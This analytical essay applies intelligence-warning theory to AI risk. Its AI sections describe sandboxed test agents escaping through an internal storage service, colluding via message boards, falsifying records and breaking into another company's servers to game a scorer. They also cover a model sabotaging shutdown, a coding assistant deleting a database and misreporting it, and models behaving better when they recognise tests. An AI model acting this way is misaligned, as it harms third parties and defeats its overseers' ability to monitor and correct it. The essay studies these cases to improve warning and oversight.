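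A successful response makes scoring even harder, because it may prevent the event. Suppose analysts correctly judge in ten crises that X has a 40 per cent chance of attacking if Y does nothing. Y reinforces every time, and this deters half the attacks. On average, X will attack twice instead of four times, and the analysts will seem to have exaggerated the danger twofold, or by more if reinforcement deters more of the attacks.

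If the analysts also state the chance of an attack once Y reinforces, here 20 per cent, others can score that figure, though they still can't test the 40 per cent. Analysts can also forecast smaller matters that Y's response is less likely to affect, such as whether X will finish its new field hospitals by the end of the month. Accuracy on such questions is only indirect evidence of good warning. In 1973, for example, Israeli analysts reported many of the signs correctly but misjudged what they meant.

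### Degrees of success

If a warning cannot be scored, an inquiry can still examine which parts of the work went well. Ikani objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures, and proposes grading them in three respects, each with five grades from full success to complete failure. The analytical grade depends on whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, the process grade on whether the warning reached the right people, and the political grade on whether those people took it seriously and considered what to do.

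The scheme makes it easier to see what needs reform. In 1973 the judgment that the probability of war was "low" reached Israel's leaders without difficulty, but it was wrong, so faster communication would not have helped. The greater problems were the analysis and the leaders' reluctance to mobilise.

Ikani's standard is also easier to meet than Grabo's, which required any necessary action to follow the warning. Under Ikani's standard, a warning can be a full success even if officials reject it on its merits. This is fairer to analysts, who do not control what a government does, but it may be little comfort to a country that is attacked.

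Ikani illustrates the scheme with British warnings about COVID-19, American warnings about Russian interference in the 2016 election, and European Union warnings before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Performance often differed across the three respects. The cases do not show whether two people grading the same warning would agree. Even with the grades, someone would have to decide whether a forecast that gave an attack a 10 per cent chance was accurate analysis if the attack then happened.

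### Whether failure is inevitable

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. He blamed the major ones mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less on analysts who missed the evidence. In his view, the usual remedies take more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones. For example, worst-case analysis may prevent some surprises but will also produce more false alarms.

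He kept to this view after the failures of 2001 and 2003. In his book *Enemies of Intelligence*, he wrote that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print*, 2007). He therefore recommended gradual reforms over radical ones. A CIA review of the book, also titled *Enemies of Intelligence*, places him among those who doubt that any reform can prevent failures, rather than those who think the right one could make intelligence nearly perfect.

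Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws from Betts's work the paradox that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. The presence of those signals reflects less badly on intelligence agencies than it seems to, because among so many reports a few will point to almost any event.

Grabo's books contain a reply to Betts, although she wrote much of it before his article appeared. She agreed that "we shall be surprised again in the future" and that no training could guarantee a warning. But she noticed that each failure came from old mistakes, and that each inquiry repeated most of the previous one's recommendations. She thought people who knew the history could avoid at least some of these mistakes.

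The Israeli record gives Betts some support. Copple notes that the Agranat commission called for more dissent and more varied views in intelligence analysis, and that similar faults reappeared before the Hamas attack fifty years later. Grabo's more modest hope is compatible with this record. In the earlier example, if better judgment had enabled Y to prepare for two more of the ten attacks, it would have prevented 60 units of loss, but eight failures would have remained.

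## Warning signs for AI developments without precedent

American analysts could build an indicator list for the Soviet army from its manuals, its exercises and the wars it had fought. Analysts warning about artificial intelligence (AI) have far less history to work from and at least three subjects to watch. A state might run a hidden AI programme, a company might make rapid progress with systems it has not released, or an AI system might act outside the limits its developers set. The third happened on a large scale in July 2026, when systems that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face.

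### Capability, preparation and intention in three settings

The table gives the nearest equivalent of each military term.

| | A state's hidden programme | A developer's internal progress | An AI system outside its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Chips, electricity, researchers and the systems they build | Unreleased systems, and how much research they can do | What the system can do with the tools and access it has |
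| Preparation | Secret purchases, guarded data centres | Larger training runs, more research handed over to AI | Probing networks, collecting passwords |
| Intention | What leaders want the programme for | Usually public | Perhaps no aim beyond the assigned task |
| Deception | Cover stories, front companies | Trade secrecy, exaggerated claims | Better behaviour in tests, false reports |
| Precedent | Secret weapons programmes | Earlier systems and their rate of improvement | Incidents in training and testing |

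Analysts can infer intentions from a costly build-up most safely when a state is behind it, because the government that pays for the preparations also decides how to use them. Even then, AI is a harder case than troops, because a large data centre has many peaceful uses, while fifteen divisions on a border have few. The cost of a data centre is therefore weak evidence of a military purpose. Purchases through front companies or a sudden halt in publishing by leading researchers would be better evidence, since a commercial project would seldom need such secrecy. But a government that only feared theft might take the same steps.

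Analysts rarely have to infer an AI company's intentions. OpenAI's stated mission, for example, concerns systems that are "generally smarter than humans". A company's progress is harder to determine, and the company may have reasons to hide it from competitors or exaggerate it to investors.

Inferring intent from ability works worst for an AI system. A model, the trained program at the core of such a system, gets its abilities from a company's training and does not choose or pay for them. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI explains that it trained the main model in the July incident to be highly persistent and to work with other copies of itself. Those abilities are evidence of what OpenAI wanted. They show that the model could do harm, but not that it was inclined to.

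Analysts who watch a government look for one decision to attack, but a company may run thousands of copies of a model at once as agents, which can use tools and take a series of actions by themselves. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment and telling the others. With 20,000 agents, there is about an 86 per cent chance that at least one will do so. A test of a few hundred agents would probably miss the behaviour.

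### What outsiders can see of states and companies

Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) write in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper, that academic papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early warning of new technologies. Their main AI example is DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model shocked American policy-makers in 2025. Most AI researchers were not shocked, because the signs of China's progress were public. But officials seldom talked to the researchers who had seen those signs.

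American export controls made the most advanced chips hard for China to get, but Chinese engineers wrote software that made better use of the chips they had. Observers had also assumed that China could not compete without the most advanced chips, because they judged its AI capability by its chips alone.

Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend continuous scanning of open sources and exercises in which scientists work under a rival's constraints. Such an exercise might well have exposed the mistake about DeepSeek, since engineers with too few chips have an obvious reason to improve their software. But DeepSeek was not hidden, so it is a poor test of whether these methods would find a secret programme. The first Soviet atomic bomb is a closer precedent. Langan Riekhof and Lin recall that it came in 1949, years before American intelligence expected it.

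They think the emergence of a technology is less likely to come as a surprise today because so much research is open. This is doubtful for the leading AI companies. The main model in the July incident was used by only a few of OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI never intended to release it. Outsiders learned of the model because it had taken part in an attack.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) grew out of a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025. It proposes a secure channel through which AI companies could report incidents to government without fear of punishment. A government hub would combine the reports, much as the Watch Committee did with reports about Soviet forces. The paper also proposes "signposts" based on what AI systems can do, such as automating substantial parts of research and development, working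 autonomously for long periods, or contributing meaningfully to military decisions.

The reporting channel addresses the problem of unreleased models better than scanning patents does, but it helps only if companies recognise what they should report. The signposts include no numbers, so two officials could watch the same company and disagree about whether AI was doing a "substantial" part of its research, as Ramsey and Boerner's judges disagreed until someone clarified the terms.

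Participants at the meeting doubted that China was racing towards the most advanced AI, because its published strategy emphasises spreading AI through existing industries. That strategy is some evidence against a secret crash programme, but the likelihood ratio is close to one, because a government with such a programme would probably publish the same strategy. The participants also noted how little outsiders know about Chinese decisions on AI.

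Estimates exist for one of the proposed signposts, autonomous work over long periods. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its existing tasks.

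Once an indicator reaches its ceiling, analysts can no longer use it to distinguish between the hypotheses that matter most. A model that could do a week's work and one that could do three months' work might both complete nearly every task METR has. To raise the ceiling, METR would need longer tasks and would have to measure how long people take to finish them. Until then, a flat line on the chart would not be evidence that progress had stopped.

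### The Institute for Security and Technology's indicators

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply indications and warning directly to AI systems. They wrote it for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, after four closed-door discussions with AI companies and researchers, follow-up interviews and two simulated crises. They define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. They list seven indicators and describe observable signs for five.

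| Indicator | What the system does | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues other goals while appearing to follow instructions | Missing or inconsistent written reasoning, invented explanations |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable users or weak oversight | None given |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs by misstatement or omission | Different answers in tests and in real use, or to different kinds of user |
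| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | None given |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains tools, access or data beyond its limits | Unexpected network connections, permission requests or data transfers |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursues a wrong goal that happened to succeed in training | Failure in new settings, success by harmful means |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less truthful or less safe | Unlogged changes to the model |

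Goal misgeneralisation is the least familiar of these. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. When they put the coin in the middle, the program ran past it to the end.

The signs of unauthorised resource acquisition are the easiest to use, because computers can log network connections and permission requests. Scheming is much harder to observe. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count gaps in the chain of thought as a sign of scheming. But they also cite research showing that models do not always write down the reasoning they use, so the likelihood ratio of a gap may be close to 1.

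To calculate a likelihood ratio for any of the seven indicators, an analyst would need to know how often it appears in systems that stay under control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collect cases in which the behaviour occurred but give no such rates. Many come from experiments designed to provoke the behaviour. In one, by the research group Palisade, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. When Palisade stated more clearly that shutdown took priority, the sabotage became less frequent but persisted in some models, so unclear instructions seem to explain only part of the behaviour.

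Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the indications appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator. At Level 5, control has failed and there is large-scale harm. They take no position on the current level.

Careful readers could disagree by two levels about where one of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' own cases belongs on the scale. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, created more than 4,000 fake user records, and wrongly told its operator that the deletion could not be undone. As an isolated incident in real use, this belongs at Level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three indicators in it: deception, self-preservation and scheming. Their criteria for Level 4 include three or more indicators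 in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm, and they don't make clear whether incidents must also be widespread.

Their classification also depends on the assistant's motive. It might have invented the records to avoid being corrected, as they suggest, or it might have learned in training to make data pass automatic checks and been mistaken about whether the deletion could be undone. The records alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

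The levels are based on the number of incidents observed and do not estimate the probability of losing control. If more researchers look for deception next year, they will probably find more of it, and the level could rise even if no system has become more dangerous. American analysts made a similar mistake when they mistook an increase in satellite pictures of Iraq for an increase in activity there. Developers could begin to correct for this by recording how often each sign appeared and how many hours of ordinary operation they had monitored.

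### When a model recognises a test

Developers usually look for these signs in tests before they release a model. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested several advanced models for scheming. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the chains of thought often showed that the models had recognised the test, and covert behaviour was less common when they did.

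Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is prone to break its limits. A test catches such a model 80 per cent of the time if the model does not recognise that it is being tested, and never raises a false alarm. If the model never recognises tests, a clean result lowers the probability to about 2 per cent. If it recognises half of them and always behaves well when it does, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 6 per cent. If it recognises every test and behaves well each time, a clean result leaves the probability at 10 per cent.

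A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise that it is being tested. Recognising a test is not evidence of bad behaviour, because a harmless model may be just as good at noticing artificial situations. The specialists whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues consulted concluded that testing before release would not be enough, and wanted developers to keep monitoring models in use. But monitoring produces a warning only if someone interprets the observations.

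### The early signs before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI kept the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments without open access to the internet, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a storage service inside OpenAI's network. They found they could also use it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

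The table follows OpenAI's own account.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | In a training run, an agent with an apparently impossible task tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed; others soon began leaving notes there | No response reported |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
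| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the test and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity made Artifactory unavailable | Staff discovered the intrusion, closed the routes they knew of, and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Agents built a new message board, reached the internet again, and ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers | The next alert came on 19 July |

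On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in. The company did not know which model was responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July, when it found that they held passwords Hugging Face had already identified as stolen.

Staff had good reason to investigate after what they saw in late May, and doing so would have taken little effort. By 27 June they had reason to stop the test. They knew that agents were communicating and using Artifactory to move through the network, so further attempts to get out were likely. Stopping would have delayed some research, but it could not have provoked an enemy, as a mobilisation might. Even a modest probability of a break-out would therefore have justified a pause.

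The same evidence did not justify forecasting that agents would attack Hugging Face, nor did it show that they wanted to harm anyone. Agents had used exposed Hugging Face passwords twice in May, but OpenAI has found no evidence that the second episode was connected with the attack.

On 27 June the staff had a seemingly innocent explanation, which was correct, that the agents were trying to complete the test. In a military crisis, learning that troops really are on an exercise makes an attack less likely. But the agents' aim of completing the test did not make a break-in less likely, because they broke into Hugging Face in order to pass it. An analyst who looks only for hostile intentions will miss this kind of danger.

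The early signs were also scattered among different people. A team saw the message board in May and on-call staff found it in June, but when Artifactory failed in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its importance. They had the known routes closed, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way out. A chronology that began in May would have shown agents looking for new routes whenever a task required something they could not reach, which would have been a reason to doubt that closing the known routes was enough.

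OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the signs could have led to an earlier response. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, one would also need to know how many similar alerts had been false alarms.

### Motives, altered records and training

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data. A later investigation suggests instead that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about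 700 had joined the attack.

The agents already had a way to produce the codes that counted as answers, but they assumed that the scorer would read their records and reject any code they had obtained improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not built that check. An analyst who knew how the scorer worked might therefore have seen no reason for the agents to attack. The French officials who thought Russia would lose too much by invading Ukraine had made a similar mistake, because Putin did not share their estimate.

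Some agents ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. This is the closest parallel in the incident to a military preparation that requires sacrifice, and it suggests that the agents were pursuing a common aim. They may have given up little, though, because some of them had already seen an improperly obtained code and wrote in their reasoning that their own chances were spoiled.

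The agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification in roughly 7 per cent of the records they evaluated, all of it on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but an altered record can also mislead a human investigator, so developers need logs that the agents cannot access.

The investigation relied heavily on AI tools that the researchers described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, although the researchers write that their report notes any removal important to their conclusions. They concentrated on 7–13 July and did not check OpenAI's report. The account of the signs in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which had an interest in how its decisions looked, though it did make the unflattering admission that staff let the test continue.

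The earliest useful evidence may have been in OpenAI's training records. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when their intended tools did not work. Some were rewarded after using forbidden methods, including one that exploited a flaw to copy the program it was supposed to recreate. Such rewards make similar behaviour more likely. A developer that finds these rewards has reason to expect trouble before any agent leaves its sandbox, and can remove them without first deciding whether the model has intentions.

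The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. The answer affects how much analysts can infer about other models from the July incident. If OpenAI's rewards were mainly responsible, the incident is a strong precedent for models trained the same way and a weaker one for the rest. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing, so the problem is probably not limited to OpenAI. To turn these cases into a prior probability, analysts would still need to know how many comparable tests ended without a break-in.

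## Who must prove what in warnings about advanced AI

Governments deciding what to do about advanced AI have to act on evidence as incomplete as any that Grabo worked with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. Officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

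The report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and its second edition appeared in February 2026. The first edition, published in January 2025, had already described the dilemma and warned that early measures might prove unnecessary. The new edition covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first included. Bengio and colleagues chose this focus because the dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is most limited.

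The evidence had also changed. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Bengio, who chairs the report, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025 and judged that current systems could not yet escape everyone's control and leave people no clear way to regain it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was not such a loss of control, because OpenAI could still stop its agents. But it happened only five months after their report came out, so an annual assessment may be out of date when officials need it.

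### Three burdens of proof

What officials do about the dilemma depends on who has to produce evidence while nobody knows whether a system is dangerous.

| Rule | Who has to produce evidence | While the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rule: restrict only after somebody has shown harm | People who want the restriction | Development continues |
| Precautionary rule: restrict when nobody can rule out danger | People who want to continue, once there is some sign of danger | Development slows or stops |
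| Safety-case rule: the developer must argue that the system is safe | The developer, from the start | Development does not go ahead |

The harm rule suits damage that starts small and that a government can reverse. Bengio and colleagues report that AI has not affected overall employment so far, but that demand for early-career workers may be falling in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. A government can watch those figures and respond as they change. This approach fails for biological weapons, because a restriction imposed after the first attack prevents none of that attack's damage. Even under the harm rule, there is now a case for restricting how developers test their models' hacking ability, because agents in such a test have broken into another company's servers.

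The precautionary rule depends on what "rule out" means. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, and will treat the danger as ruled out below 1 per cent. To get there, a clean test result would have to be 11 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If safe models always pass, the test has to catch about 91 per cent of dangerous ones. A developer with weaker tests could not rule the danger out, and one that ran no tests might never see a sign of it.

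The best argument for the safety-case rule is that the developer has the evidence, sometimes about models that outsiders do not know exist. But the rule governs what a developer may do, and should not change anyone's estimate of how dangerous the system is. American analysts confused this kind of rule with an estimate before the Iraq war, when they began to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction.

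### OpenAI's ratings, from biology to Astra

OpenAI has applied the precautionary rule to itself through its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets levels for dangerous capabilities. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

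When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the model as High capability in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* later said the company was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to which OpenAI gave that rating, again as a precaution.

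These ratings are judgments of capability. They do not indicate how likely anyone is to use that capability, and neither did the CIA's statement of 3 August 1968 that the Soviet army was ready to enter Czechoslovakia. The ratings also give no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether "cannot rule out" means 2 per cent or 60.

OpenAI acted on such a judgment about GPT-6 Astra and then investigated it. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all the model's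 agents for dangerous actions.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It started that run on 28 August, after setting new security requirements.

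OpenAI settled the question about Astra's ability on 1 September, and *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen the answers in training, so staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did well again, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of an operating system, and OpenAI rated the model Critical.

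The precaution proved justified within a month, though one confirmed suspicion cannot show how many of OpenAI's other precautionary ratings were right. The early announcement was useful regardless, because the company tightened its controls while it was still finding out whether the model needed them.

OpenAI nevertheless began releasing Astra on 3 September, because it judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. It initially limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In one set of tests, the model refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried eight times would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also relied on separate systems that watch for misuse.

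In another test, staff offered the models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of cases and Astra in none. But OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor in tests of evading oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Astra sometimes detected that it was being watched and changed its explanations to suit the study, so the absence of attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

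### Asking the developer to make the case

After OpenAI concluded that Astra was dangerous without safeguards, it had to argue that the safeguards were good enough before it could release the model. Engineers call a formal argument like this a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures kill people have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them too.

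On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

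Its guidelines require a developer to review the rewards used in training, test whether the model recognises tests, and plan how to stop a run. Senior leaders must approve the run, and dissenters get a chance to explain in advance how it might go wrong. Grabo would have welcomed the provision for dissenters. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the full list would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants developers to record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it.

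OpenAI's conduct around that time gives the proposal some support. Before publishing the guidelines, the company had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models because one of them had got past its internet restrictions. In the week the guidelines came out, it cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its authority. It resumed training on 1 October, after adding safeguards. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems (Singh, Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). The safeguards OpenAI had considered sufficient for resuming may therefore have had gaps.

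By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. An internal advisory group may review the company's decisions, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI has also given four outside organisations access to some of its internal resources. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developer and whether OpenAI could detect it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

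The assessors' access matters because a developer's staff may be able to write a persuasive safety argument for an unsafe model. Suppose 10 per cent of models are unsafe, and assessors accept the arguments for 90 per cent of safe models and 60 per cent of unsafe ones. Acceptance then lowers the chance that a model is unsafe only from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent. If better access let the assessors reject 90 per cent of unsafe models, acceptance would lower that chance to about 1 per cent.

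At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building models beyond each agreed threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) adds that the first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its models. To measure progress, the company suggested combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits.

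Alek Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that the whole approach may fail. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may work less well than expected. A rule that only blocks dangerous releases also does nothing about a model that somebody steals before release. OpenAI's training guidelines partly address this objection because they apply before release.

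His other main objection is that nobody knows how to show that a model capable of doing great harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on personal judgment, and commercial pressure would push them towards approval. Safety engineers also have to begin by deciding what belongs to the system and under what conditions people will use it. Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that trying to do this for a highly capable AI immediately raises scientific problems. The July incident is a simple example, since OpenAI had not expected its storage service to become part of how the agents worked together.

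Westover would slow development now, for example by keeping new models out of AI research for six months or limiting the computing power used for that research. A fixed delay is easier to check than a safety argument, but it would delay a harmless model as long as a dangerous one.

### What the sceptics dispute

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Factories got the full benefit of electric motors only after redesigning their buildings and working methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI at a similar pace. They think ordinary measures such as audits and limited access can keep AI systems under control. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who may build AI, partly because restrictions would concentrate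 power in a few companies. Narayanan was a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, and Kapoor was in its writing group.

The Hugging Face attack supports part of their view. The agents exploited conventional security failures, and stricter limits on their access might have stopped them. But slow adoption gave no protection, because the danger came from a model that only a few OpenAI employees were using.

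In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there is no suitable set of past cases and nobody can check whether forecasters are good at judging such rare events. They object to a government limiting people's freedom on the basis of estimates that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong argument against relying on one precise figure, but a government still has to judge the risk, because doing nothing also assumes that the probability is too low to justify acting.

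Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that language models are too unreliable to become generally intelligent just by growing larger. In September 2026 he disputed the claim that Astra was a general intelligence. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, but he argues that alarm about imminent superintelligence distracts from the harm that unreliable systems already do. He may be right about general intelligence, but Astra could find unknown flaws in protected software without being generally intelligent. Doubts about one forecast are therefore a poor reason to dismiss a more specific warning.

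Officials who oppose restrictions on AI usually stress the harm those restrictions could do. Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. President Trump vowed in September 2026 never to "stifle" AI. Many officials also fear that China will overtake the United States. Westover accepts that too long a pause could let an adversary build powerful AI first, but thinks the American lead of several months allows a shorter one.

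The threshold formula separates these disputes. Suppose a government can delay a model's release by three months at a cost of $3 billion. Severe harm would cost $300 billion, and the delay would avert half of that loss. One adviser puts the chance of such harm at 1 per cent and another at 5 per cent. The figures are invented, apart from the scale of the loss, which fits OpenAI's definition.

| Assumption | Threshold | Adviser at 1% | Adviser at 5% |
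|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2% | Release | Delay |
| The delay costs $30 billion | 20% | Release | Release |
| The delay averts only a tenth of the loss | 10% | Release | Release |
| The loss would be $3 trillion | 0.2% | Delay | Delay |
| The delay has a 5% chance of causing the same harm, by helping a less careful rival | 11% | Release | Release |

The advisers' disagreement about probability affects the decision only in the row with the original figures. Vance's objection implies a higher cost of delay, and the fear of China applies to the last row. Westover's cliff applies to the third row, because a delay that starts too late will prevent less harm. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute both the probability and how much a restriction would achieve.

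Their preference for resilience also makes sense in these terms. If a government could prevent a tenth of the loss by spending $0.1 billion on security for hospitals and power stations, it should do so at any probability above about 0.3 per cent, and both advisers would agree. The calculation omits deaths and does not address whether a company may impose a risk on people who will not share its profits.

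### What a median forecast can hide

Experts disagree widely about how soon AI might transform research and work. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the expert panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If it did arrive, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for a group of forecasters with excellent records. The institute counted AI as generally intelligent only if it outperformed nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

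The AI Futures Project, which published Westover's article, expects much faster change. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI systems automating AI research during 2027. In an update a year later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At four months per doubling, AI would progress from completing 16-hour tasks half the time to completing a month's work half the time in a little over a year. But the trend may not continue, and success on self-contained test tasks may not carry over to real research.

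A paper that appeared in late September 2026 considered whether AI could speed up its own development, with each generation helping to build a better one, a process often called an intelligence explosion. Its more than 20 authors included senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Brazilian magazine *Exame* reported that, on some tentative extrapolations, by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. The paper asked governments to find out quickly what was happening inside the companies.

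These forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest. AI might automate much computer research in 2028 and still fall short of professionals in some other occupation until 2050. But a government worried about an intelligence explosion needs to know when AI might automate the research, and the later date could badly mislead it.

A median can hide a warning even when everyone answers the same question. Suppose eight experts put the chance of a disaster by 2030 at 1 per cent and two put it at 30. The median is 1 per cent and the mean nearly 7, so an official whose threshold for acting is 2 per cent would act on the mean but not on the median. The two experts who gave the higher estimate may be wrong, or they may work for a developer and have seen models that the others have not. The official should ask for their reasons before choosing either figure.

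A median date is also a poor guide to near-term danger. Multiplying the median expert's 80 per cent by one half gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of general intelligence by 2050, but it doesn't give the chance by 2030. Few people would ignore a 5 per cent chance of a flood this year just because the most likely date was decades away.

### Weighing interested witnesses

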